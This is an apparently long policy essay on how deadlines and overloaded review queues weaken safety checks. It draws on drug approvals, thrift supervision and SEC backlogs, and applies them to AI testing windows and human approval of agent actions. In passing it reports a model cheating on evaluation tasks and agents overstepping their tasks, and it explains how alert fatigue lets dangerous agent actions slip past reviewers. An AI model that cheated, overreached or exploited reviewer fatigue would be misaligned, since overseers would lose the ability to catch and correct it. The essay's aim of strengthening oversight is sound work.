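Deadlines may also reduce the use of outside advice. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs with a review deadline were less likely to go to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses difficult applications. Last-minute approvals also seemed less likely to go to a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

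The incentives favour speed. A missed deadline is immediately visible and can threaten the agency's funding. The damage from a poor label may take years to appear, and few people will then connect it to a hurried review. An AI safety team has the same incentives if managers track its turnaround time every week but learn about the flaws it missed only after an incident.

### Deadlines that no law sets

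Reviewers also seem to rush to finish before dates that carry no formal penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined 3,312 approvals from the US and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the US and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last third of each month.

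Drug approvals also rose before holidays, but only where people celebrate them. US approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Before Lunar New Year, approvals increased in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the US or Europe. Formal targets don't explain this pattern, since US target dates for drug reviews depend on the submission date and the FDA counts its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", the desire to start a new period without old work.

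Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The estimate is similar in the US and Europe, though the US figure narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate may be slightly too low because drugs are compared with others approved in the same year, and a December drug has had up to 11 fewer months on the market to collect reports.

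The researchers also tested whether companies time the submission of their riskiest drugs to get a hurried December decision. Drugs that the FDA approved in December had more adverse effects, but drugs whose submission dates made them due in December did not, which suggests that the cause is the review rather than the application. When December's share of a year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, adverse-effect reports per drug approved in December rose by about 10%.

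This study has a larger sample than the work on formal deadlines, but adverse-effect reports are a weaker measure than withdrawals. Doctors fail to report many real reactions, and a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. The US results held after the researchers controlled for how widely people used each drug.

They propose limiting each month's approvals to twice the average of the preceding 11 months. On the averages above, that would make little difference in the US, where December has about 1.95 times as many approvals as a typical month. Outside the US the ratio is about 2.9. They also propose a "holding tank", in which reviewers look again at approvals made in busy periods before the drugs go on sale. An AI team could do the same with decisions from the last days of a quarter, if it could delay those releases by a week or two.

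### Weighing earlier access against harm

Even if deadlines cause some harm, patients may gain more from getting drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound on the harm was 56,000 life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

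On these figures, the law did much more good than harm. But the upper bound on harm covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out the effects of a poor label on a drug that stays on sale. The estimate also covers the whole law, including the extra reviewers. If staffing produced most of the gain in speed, Congress might have achieved most of the benefit with looser deadlines and less bunching.

Cohen and colleagues estimated only the harm from rushing. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year in the US and EU by 1,200 adverse-effect reports per drug and took 20% of the result, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which implies 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. The calculation assumes that rushing explains the whole association and that the drug caused every reported death. The researchers could not measure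 the benefit to patients, and they point out that faster review could be an improvement overall if regulators are usually too cautious. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would make little sense.

Reviewers can sometimes save time without cutting the final review. Under the FDA's breakthrough designation, agency staff advise a company intensively during its trials. Amitabh Chandra, Jennifer Kao, Kathleen Miller and Ariel Stern found that the designation shortened late-stage development by 23%, and they found no sign that the drugs were less safe. An AI developer could similarly involve testers during training, so they do not have to learn how a system works in the week before launch.

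Agencies can also save time by postponing some work until after approval, but this is safe only if the work gets finished. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the safety and effectiveness studies that the FDA let companies postpone are behind schedule or overdue. These studies matter because problems often emerge after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* reports that the FDA took a safety action on 23% of 560 new drugs over a median follow-up of 12 years.

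### Priority review as a queue with two classes

A priority target gives some applications a shorter wait, and in a queue that time has to come from somewhere. Suppose reviewers always take waiting priority cases before standard ones but never interrupt a review already under way. If both classes take equally long to review, the mean waits are

priority wait = R / (1 − p)

standard wait = R / [(1 − p) × (1 − u)]

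where u is total utilisation, p is the part of it that comes from priority cases, and R = u × s(1 + v)/2 is the average time until the current review ends. With two-week reviews and v = 1:

| Utilisation | Priority share of cases | Priority wait | Standard wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 2.5 weeks | 24.7 weeks |
| 90% | 40% | 2.8 weeks | 28.1 weeks |
| 60% | 30% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 60% | 40% | 1.6 weeks | 3.9 weeks |

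The average over all cases stays at 18 weeks in both 90% rows. Promoting a tenth of the cases adds more than three weeks to each remaining standard case in the busy queue, but only about two days in the queue with slack.

Under a law Congress passed in 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a priority review voucher, which it can use on any other drug or sell. Later laws added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and some other needs. The GAO reported in 2020 that vouchers had sold for $67 million to $350 million. Buyers use them on drugs with large expected sales, which may not be the ones patients need most urgently. FDA officials told the GAO that vouchers make it harder for the agency to set its own priorities.

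Vouchers probably delay other drugs only slightly. Cohen and colleagues put the number of new drug applications at 100 to 150 a year. If companies used five vouchers a year among 125 applications, the priority share would rise from 30% to 34%, which would add about 1.3 weeks to the standard wait at 90% utilisation. No study seems to have isolated such a delay in real applications. The effect might not show up in waiting times, since standard drugs have target dates too. Reviewers could meet both sets of dates by spending less time on each standard drug or by neglecting work that has no target date.

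In June 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, announced a pilot program for much faster drug reviews. Its national priority vouchers aimed for a decision one to two months after the agency accepted an application, partly by having companies submit more material in advance. In November 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot.

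AI developers can informally create the same kind of lane when they move a flagship launch to the front of the safety team's queue. The team could at least record which cases the launch pushed back and how long they waited.

### Clearing the generic-drug backlog

In July 2012, Congress passed its first user-fee law for generic drugs, the cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The fee programme, worth about $300 million a year, began that October, when about 2,900 applications were waiting. The FDA promised to give 90% of the backlog a first decision within five years, and it reached that goal early. The GAO found that the average first review fell from 26 months for applications submitted in fiscal year 2013 to about 14 months for those submitted in 2015.

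A first decision often didn't finish the case. Only 12% of the generic drug applications the GAO examined from 2015 to 2017 won approval in their first round. The rest went back to the companies, and most returned to the queue later. A manager who counted only first decisions would think the backlog was gone while much of the work remained.

The new targets also initially left out older applications. Only those submitted from the programme's third year onwards had firm dates, so a company that had applied earlier could wait without one. The FDA later gave many of the older cases informal targets. An AI regulator that introduced deadlines only for new models would create the same problem for models already in use.

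### Review times after the 2025 staff cuts

In 2025 the FDA lost a large part of its workforce through layoffs, retirements and resignations. Its two main centres for drugs and biological products lost 940 people in the last quarter of the fiscal year and gained ten, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. At first the effect on new drugs was hard to see. Of the 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted them for review, and in both cases the agency had extended the review to study new data. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reported that median review times matched the targets.

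These figures can miss a slowdown. A count of drugs approved in 2025 leaves out any application still pending at the end of the year. A median can stay on target while the slowest tenth of reviews gets much slower. The agency's *Performance Report to Congress* gives a rate of 100% for drugs with new active ingredients submitted in fiscal year 2025, but the figures are preliminary. Across all submission types with review targets, 1,672 cases (42%) were still open and not yet due.

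Other measures suggest some strain. The bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11% of its review deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The FDA Group cites a drop in on-time approvals from the usual 85–90% to 78% in the second half of the year. The drop may reflect refusals as well as delays, because Becker's describes a similar RBC series as an approval rate.

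Teams under pressure are likely to protect the work that others measure most closely. For submissions from fiscal year 2024, the FDA met all ten of its review goals but only 25 of 32 goals for meetings, replies and other procedures. The staff cuts did not create this gap, which existed before the worst of them, but it suggests where a shortage might appear first. A company that cannot get a meeting with the agency during its trials may submit a worse application a year later, and the FDA can still finish reviewing that application on time.

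The shortage continued into November 2026, when the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs and a lawyer who advises companies on regulation expected little relief in the near term (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Because the agency must train many replacements, its capacity will take time to recover even after it fills these jobs.

### Testing windows for AI models

AI testers usually work to a launch date that the developer chooses, often because of competition. The testing window runs from the day they get access to a model to the day it goes on sale. Unlike a drug company, the developer can launch without the testers' decision.

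The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to the launch party before it knew the results. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities did not emerge until two months into testing. The same month METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's o3 after about three weeks of access. METR caught the model cheating in 1% to 2% of task attempts, but warned that limited time and access might have left other problems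 undiscovered.

Adding people cannot always make up for a short review window. A review that takes 800 hours would need 20 full-time testers to finish in one week. That may be possible for automated tests, but some work has to happen in sequence. When a tester finds an odd behaviour, the tester needs time to learn what causes it, the developer needs time to fix it, and the testers then need time to check the fix. If each round takes a week, a three-week window allows three rounds at most, whatever the size of the team.

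The model may also change during the window. The Financial Times reported that testers often work on an earlier version than the one the public gets. A deadline rule should therefore specify which changes restart the window. If every small update restarted it, testing would never end, but letting developers change the model freely on the last day would make the earlier results much less useful. The FDA can extend a drug review when a company submits major new data, and an AI team could extend its window when a model gains a new tool or further training.

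None of these cases shows that short windows caused more harm. To find out, a developer could copy the drug studies and record, for each release, how many days the testers had, how much of the planned testing they had finished at launch, and what incidents followed. The drug researchers could not settle their dispute with more than 300 approvals. As with the bank method, then, only a company that reviews thousands of products is likely to get an answer soon.

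### What happens when time runs out

A deadline's effect on safety depends on what happens if the reviewer hasn't finished by then. The system can go ahead automatically, stay blocked until the review ends, or go ahead once someone has explained why the review is incomplete.

| If the reviewer misses the date | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The product goes ahead | New US drugs from 1938 to 1962 | Overload lets products through without a full review |
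| The product stays blocked | New US drugs since 1962 | Useful products can wait indefinitely |
| Someone must explain | The FDA's reports to Congress on missed targets | An explanation may change nothing |

Under the US drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the agency gave an application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer who thought the safety data were poor. She could not let the application wait, so she repeatedly told the company that it was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was still not on sale in the US when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval for new drugs.

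Default approval still applies to clinical trials. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the FDA stops it. This rule is easier to defend than default approval for sale, because a trial exposes few people and doctors watch them closely. A limited release of an AI product to a few hundred users, with monitoring, might justify the same rule.

Whether to block a late case depends on how long the rest of the review will take. Suppose that finishing it has a chance p of preventing a harm of size H, and that each week of delay costs b in lost benefits. Blocking is then worthwhile if

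extra wait < p × H / b

If p is 2%, H is 5,000 units and b is 10 units a week, holding the release is worthwhile for up to ten weeks. At 90% utilisation, the extra wait could easily be longer than that. A block therefore works best when the reviewer has enough capacity or can move the case to the front of the queue. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, H may be so large that a block is worthwhile even if the review takes months.

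What happens by default when a reviewer misses a deadline also affects how developers and reviewers behave. If the product is approved automatically, a developer gains by submitting a confusing file late and answering questions slowly. If it stays blocked, the developer has a strong incentive to help the reviewer finish, but the reviewer can avoid blame by never deciding. The FDA currently blocks drugs until it approves them and has public targets for its reviews. This puts pressure on both sides, but it also produces the bunching described above.

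A duty to explain suits reviewers who have no power to stop a release. A rule could require the developer to publish, on launch day, which planned tests were unfinished, why it did not wait and when it will complete them. This takes little effort and gives outsiders something to check. But the overdue drug studies show how easily a company can put off promised work once its product is earning money. A second date, after which the developer must restrict the product if the tests are still incomplete, would give it a reason to finish them on time.

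## What overload does to the quality of review

Reviewers with too many cases have a reason to hurry every day, not just when a deadline is near. The waiting formula leaves this out because it treats the length and quality of a review as fixed, however long the queue gets. An overloaded team can shorten its reviews, look closely only at the most suspicious cases, drop cases or approve them by habit. All of these keep the queue short, so waiting times can stay low while the reviews get worse.

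### Missed flaws return as work

Bartolucci and Vivo use a curve to describe what extra review time achieves. If a reviewer spends r hours on a case, the chance that a flaw escapes is

p(r) = p_min + (p_start − p_min) × e^(−κr)

Here p_start is the chance with no review, p_min is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Each hour removes the same fraction of the risk that review can still remove, so the early hours reduce the risk most.

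Because escaped flaws can return to the same team as new work, the average time a case takes is

total hours = r + p(r) × hours per repair

Suppose a team has 4,000 hours a year and receives ten cases. Without review, a flaw would escape in 45% of cases, and no amount of review could bring that below 5%. Every 100 hours of review halves the part of the risk that review can remove, and each escaped flaw later takes the team 1,000 hours to deal with.

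| Review hours per case | Chance a flaw escapes | Expected repair hours | Total hours per case | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 450 | 450 | 113% |
| 50 | 33% | 333 | 383 | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 250 | 350 | 88% |
| 200 | 15% | 150 | 350 | 88% |
| 300 | 10% | 100 | 400 | 100% |
| 400 | 7.5% | 75 | 475 | 119% |

A team that spends 400 hours reviewing each case can get out of overload by cutting its reviews to 200 hours. Cutting them further, to 100 hours, lets more flaws reach users and doesn't reduce the total load, because the extra repairs take up all the time saved on review. Below 100 hours, shorter reviews increase the total load.

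The manager may not notice this for some time, because repairs come later than reviews. Suppose the team cuts each review from 200 hours to 50. At first it spends 500 hours a year on reviews and 1,500 on repairs left over from the earlier, more careful reviews, so utilisation drops from 88% to 50%. As flaws from the shorter reviews surface, repairs rise to about 3,300 hours and utilisation to 96%. By then, the manager may have used the apparent slack to take on more cases.

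The calculation also assumes that the team deals with its own mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a process looks more efficient than it is if customers or other departments have to deal with the errors it misses. Regulators are normally in this situation. When a regulator misses a flaw in an AI model, the developer does most of the repair work and the public suffers the harm, so the flaws missed in very short reviews may never add to the regulator's workload.

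### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Reviewers who check less under pressure are not necessarily careless. An hour spent on one case is an hour that other cases wait, and Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a reviewer should respond when that hour becomes more expensive. The reviewer picks the review length r that minimises

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

where θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, K is the loss if a flaw escapes, and π is the chance, judging by a quick look, that the case has one. (For simplicity, this version assumes that enough review would catch every flaw.) The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the expected loss from a miss. The first hour of review reduces the expected loss by about κ × K × π. If that is less than θ, the reviewer should not start. The case therefore gets a review only if

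π > θ / (κK)

Above this threshold, the reviewer continues until one more hour would prevent less harm than it costs.

Suppose again that 100 hours of review halve the remaining risk, and that an escaped flaw does 1,000 units of harm. When an hour of reviewer time is valued at 0.35 units, the threshold is 5%. The table shows what happens as that value doubles twice.

| Suspected chance of a flaw | Review when an hour costs 0.35 | When it costs 0.7 | When it costs 1.4 |
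|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 hours | None | None |
| 20% | 200 hours | 100 hours | None |
| 40% | 300 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours |

Each doubling doubles the threshold and shortens every remaining review by 100 hours. It also doubles the risk left in the cases the reviewer examines, from 5% to 10% and then to 20%. An overloaded team therefore misses more flaws even in the systems it considers most suspicious.

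In the full model, each hour of review carries a penalty because it makes every other case wait. Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrative example keeps the number of cases constant but makes risky ones more common. The penalty per hour roughly triples, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore becomes much more selective just as more cases deserve a close look, even though utilisation rises only from 50% to 62% and the team is still far from overload.

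It is straightforward to prove that the threshold rises with the cost of an hour. Proving that this cost rises with the workload requires further conditions, and Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that this increase is "not automatic", since a reviewer who skips cases also changes the load. The equations can have more than one solution for the same workload, including one with careful reviews and short waits and another with hasty reviews and long waits. A team stuck in the second state might need temporary extra capacity to get out, though the model doesn't describe how a team moves between states.

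Checking less is the right response to overload only if the reviewer counts the full harm from a missed problem. If that harm is 1,000 units but the reviewer's employer bears only 250, the reviewer will set the threshold for checking four times too high.

### Thresholds that change with the backlog

Many AI systems already sort their own work, deciding most cases automatically and escalating the rest to people. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study how the rule for escalation should change from moment to moment. Their best policy escalates a case when

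expected cost of the AI's errors ≥ cost of a review + cost of making the queue one case longer

Suppose the expected loss from letting the AI decide a case is 100 units times the case's risk score, and each review adds a loss of 5 units. If the queue is almost empty, one more case adds 5 units of loss from delay, so the system should escalate cases with a risk score of 10% or more. If 20 cases are waiting and one more adds 25 units of loss from delay, the threshold rises to 30%. Wang and Rachev prove that under this policy the threshold never falls as the backlog grows.

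The AI can also become less reliable, for instance because users start asking it for different things. Suppose every error risk doubles, making the expected loss 200 units times the score. With the same backlog as before, the threshold should fall from 30% to 15%. But if the problem is likely to last, many more cases will need review in the coming weeks, and places in the queue become more valuable. If adding one more case now causes more than 55 units of loss through delay, the threshold should rise above 30% instead.

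Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the first effect is at least as large as the second for every case and every backlog. This condition is hard to meet, because a drop in reliability may barely change the risk of the safest cases. A manager therefore can't assume that sending more cases to people is always the right response to a less reliable AI.

No threshold can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a week, and its owner's safety standard requires people to review 40 of them in normal weeks and 120 in weeks when the AI is unreliable. The reviewers can handle 60 a week. If the AI is unreliable 20% of the time, the standard requires an average of 56 reviews a week, so the team can keep up in the long run. But ten unreliable weeks in a row add 600 cases to the backlog, which then take 30 normal weeks to clear. If the AI is unreliable 30%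 of the time, the average rises to 64, and the team must either break the safety standard or let the backlog grow without limit.

This result assumes that a case is safe while it waits, like a payment that a bank holds until someone approves it. If people already use the AI products in the queue, harm can occur while cases wait, even if the queue stays within its limits.

AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Presumably it was easier to tell which of the second system's answers were likely to be wrong.

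### How many alerts to send to people

Both models assume that a review is as good at the end of a long day as at the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption in a simulation of a coding agent whose riskier actions go to a human for approval.

The simulation uses 125 actions, such as running shell commands or deploying code, chosen to include many difficult cases. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block and 42 as safe. Simple rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and the guard (the software that decides which actions need approval) escalates every action that scores above a threshold. A dangerous action gets through if the guard doesn't escalate it or the human misses it.

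The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of alerts reaches a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each alert, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, the chance is 80% at the 60th alert and 20% from the 90th onwards.

| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
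|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, the best policy sends 90 actions to the reviewer and lets through about 18 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 lets through about 32. Choosing the best threshold can help nearly as much as adding a second reviewer. With a capacity of 25 and the best threshold, 42% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when the capacity is 50 and the guard escalates everything.

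Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people, and says that the result follows directly from it. The real curve could be flatter, or reviewers could recover after a break, which the simulation does not allow. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is probably too generous. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, whereas most of what a real agent does is routine.

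The result also depends on the order of the alerts. Extra alerts do harm because they use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous actions arrive. If the reviewer could sort all 125 actions and check the riskiest first, the extra alerts would come last and could only help, since even the tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Sorting is possible for a weekly batch of reports but not for an agent that stops and waits for permission every few minutes. The case for sending fewer alerts is therefore strongest for live approvals.

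Which actions count as dangerous is also a matter of judgment. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the agreement between them was only moderate (a kappa score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The 22% and 39% are measured against one person's labels, so the comparison between them is more useful than either number alone.

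### How people oversee AI agents

Experiments with people suggest that reviewers miss a lot even without a long queue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence that did reveal it.

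In terms of Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, these reviewers had a low κ for silent defects. More time would help them little if they spent it on the same general checks. A team should therefore record what its reviewers tested as well as how long they spent.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that they checked less when they were short of time and when the AI had been right many times before. Some did this deliberately for unimportant tasks. Others said they might not notice they were checking less at the time, or realised only when something went wrong. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell their manager that their standards have slipped.

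In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked let through 96 of the 238 requests (40%) in which the agent overstepped its task. People who had written their own permission rules in advance approved 67% of the overstepping actions that still reached them. They saw only the actions that their rules referred to them, so the higher rate does not show that writing rules makes people careless. The 40% rate is much worse than that of the reviewer in Turan's simulation, who makes no mistakes when fresh.

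Neither experiment measured how performance changes as the workload grows, so the evidence on that comes from users' own accounts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents that handle files. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have faced in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports come only from people who had trouble, so they cannot show how often approval fails overall.

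AI companies have noticed the same pattern. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. There is fairly good evidence that the problem exists, but nobody seems to have measured how review quality changes with the number of alerts, which a manager would need to know to judge how many a day are too many.

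### When the thrift supervisors quit

The best evidence of what happens when oversight collapses comes from an office move. The US government had twelve districts for supervising savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the ninth district's office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than relocate. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they shared responsibility for almost 500 thrifts across five states.

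Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment because it was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts, and federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district remained under the same rules as those elsewhere. They compared the two groups before and after the move.

The number of examinations fell by 28%. That understates the loss, because most of the later examinations were visits of less than a day, where examiners had previously stayed for several. Meanwhile the thrifts changed how they did business:

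| Outcome | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Share of assets in risky property investments | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and more than 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in total assets | 15% to 21% faster |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without accounting devices | Down about 1 point |

The unsupervised thrifts looked safer than before on reported capital, but they had less real capital and were using accounting items such as goodwill to hide it. This should worry anyone who relies on companies' own reports. A regulator too busy to check AI developers' declarations could similarly see the declarations improve while the systems get worse.

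Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised a thrift's chance of failure by about five percentage points, causing roughly 24 additional failures in the district and costing the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These estimates are less certain than the changes in lending because they are based on how similar risks affected thrifts in other districts. Overstretched supervisors also closed failing thrifts late. Failed thrifts in the ninth district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed, and their failures cost more relative to their size.

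The extra risk-taking also appeared in a comparison between Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil, so a local boom in the district's oil-dependent economy probably doesn't fully explain it. Similar commercial banks in the ninth district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. The timing also suggests that supervision mattered, because the extra risk-taking stopped growing when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations in early 1986.

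Bartolucci and Vivo's model treats the share of flawed cases as fixed, but the thrifts took more risks when supervision fell. If AI developers behave the same way, an overloaded team will miss more flaws and also receive worse systems to review. The comparison is imperfect, because supervision in the ninth district almost disappeared, and Congress had recently allowed thrifts to enter riskier businesses. A developer facing a slightly overworked regulator may barely react.

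### Backlogs at the SEC

The closest evidence on milder, more typical overload comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigates companies that mislead investors. In *Wearing out the Watchdog*, Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024) counted the open investigations at each SEC office and looked at what happened when a company in that office's area restated its accounts (corrected figures it had already published).

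*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that an SEC office was 10.4% less likely to investigate a restatement when its backlog was one standard deviation above average. When the office did investigate, a similar increase in backlog made enforcement action 19.4% less likely. If both effects apply together, a restatement is about 28% less likely to end in enforcement. Investigations at busy offices also took longer and led to smaller penalties.

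A smaller share of busy offices' investigations ended in enforcement, so the investigations themselves probably got worse, as the model of shorter reviews predicts. If the offices had merely become more selective, investigating only the strongest cases, that share should have risen.

Busy SEC offices were less likely to investigate the restatements with the largest losses for shareholders, rather than dropping small cases first, even though investor harm was one of the agency's stated priorities. They continued to investigate restatements that involved revenue or heavy insider selling, which were also priorities. In an earlier version of the study, Bonsall and colleagues found that busy offices dropped complex restatements and larger companies.

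Reviewers probably put these cases off because they take longer. Doing so can be sensible under the c-mu rule, but a team that always has short cases waiting will never reach the long ones. For an AI regulator, the neglected case might be the most capable general-purpose model.

Bonsall and colleagues found modest evidence that companies that escaped investigation when the SEC was busy later had less reliable accounts and lower stock returns than companies it investigated in quiet periods. Private lawsuits did not make up for the drop in SEC actions. Shareholders brought fewer class actions too, presumably because those lawsuits often build on what the SEC finds. An AI regulator should not assume that courts or journalists will catch what it is too busy to pursue.

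The SEC study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the thrift study, because it had no event like the office move that changed the backlog for unrelated reasons. A wave of unusual restatements could fill an office's queue and also contain cases that are harder to prove. But the two studies agree on the direction of the effect, and the SEC study covers the ordinary variation in workload that most teams face.

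### Warning signs a manager can measure

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation" can go unnoticed for a long time before any system fails. A team can detect it earlier using four measurements from its own records.

The age of the oldest open case is harder to distort than the average wait, which, like the FDA's review times, is calculated only from finished cases. If a team finishes 39 cases in two weeks each and leaves one untouched for 60 weeks, its average is still two weeks. A team that ranks cases by risk will deliberately leave some low-risk ones waiting a long time, so it should report the age of the oldest case in each risk tier.

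Hours per case show whether reviews are getting shorter. Counting reviews is not enough. In the thrift district's records, for example, a brief visit and a week-long examination each counted as one. The manager should compare similar cases, because an influx of simple products will lower the average even if nobody is rushing. Calendar time can't replace hours because it includes time when nobody is working on the case, which is probably why SEC investigations took longer when offices were busy.

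The share of cases closed without findings tends to rise when reviewers stop looking closely, but in a small team it also changes by chance. If about half of all cases normally have no findings, a team that closes 40 cases a year would need to see a change of about 22 percentage points between two years to be confident that it was real. A team that closes 450 cases a year would need to see a change of 7 points.

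The number of faults found after clearance is the most direct measure of what reviews missed. To count them, a team has to link each later incident to the review that cleared the system. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend recording these links, and point out that rare, expensive failures take a long time to show up. The team should also follow every system for the same period, such as six months, because a system cleared last week has had little time to fail.

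None of these measurements is reliable by itself. The table compares a period when the systems really are getting safer with one when the reviews are getting shallower.

| Measurement | Safer systems | Shallower reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest case | Falls | May fall too |
| Hours per case | Fall | Fall |
| Share closed without findings | Rises | Rises |
| Faults found after clearance, per cleared case | Fall | Rise |

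Only the last row separates the two, and it changes the slowest. A manager who sees the middle two rows change together should therefore have a second reviewer recheck some recently cleared cases, without waiting for incidents. A rise in later faults could also mean that users have started reporting more, which a recheck would help rule out.

Live approvals of an agent's actions provide quicker signals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are high. A falling rate of disagreement is a reason to check for a problem but doesn't prove there is one, because reviewers will also object less if the agent improves.

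A team can also write down how suspicious a case has to look before it gets a full review, and record every change. In the models, this threshold rises automatically with the backlog, and in a real team it may rise without anyone deciding to raise it. This record would let the manager see how much scrutiny the team has given up to keep its queue short.

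## Ways to relieve an overloaded queue

The easiest way to relieve an overloaded queue is to stop doing work that prevents little harm. A manager can start without new money or anyone else's cooperation, so it makes sense to try this before slowing arrivals, bringing in AI or borrowing staff.

### Cutting and grouping the work

Suppose a company's safety team has 4,000 review hours a year and receives 100 cases that take 50 hours each. The team needs 5,000 hours, so its utilisation is 125%. If reviewers spend four hours per case copying out information that product teams have already supplied, dropping that step saves 400 hours and lowers utilisation to 115%.

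The team can find such steps by checking which part of the review produced each past finding. Cutting hours across the board is simpler but riskier. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Grouping saves more when many products share a model. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases use the same model, and reviewers spend 20 hours of each case testing it. One shared review of 200 hours would replace 1,200 hours of repeated tests, and utilisation would fall from 115% to 90%. Reviewers would still spend the other 26 hours of each case on what the product itself adds.

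Model updates reduce the saving. If the developer releases four a year and the team tests every version, the saving falls from 1,000 hours to 400. The extra testing is useful because it covers versions the team would otherwise have missed, but at 105% utilisation the team is still overloaded.

Sharing also means fewer chances to catch a subtle flaw. If each 20-hour test had an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of 60 tests would almost certainly find it, while a single review ten times as long would find it about 65% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, since separate reviewers tend to run similar tests. The team could use some of the saved hours to have a second person test the model in a different way.

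### Limiting the load on each reviewer

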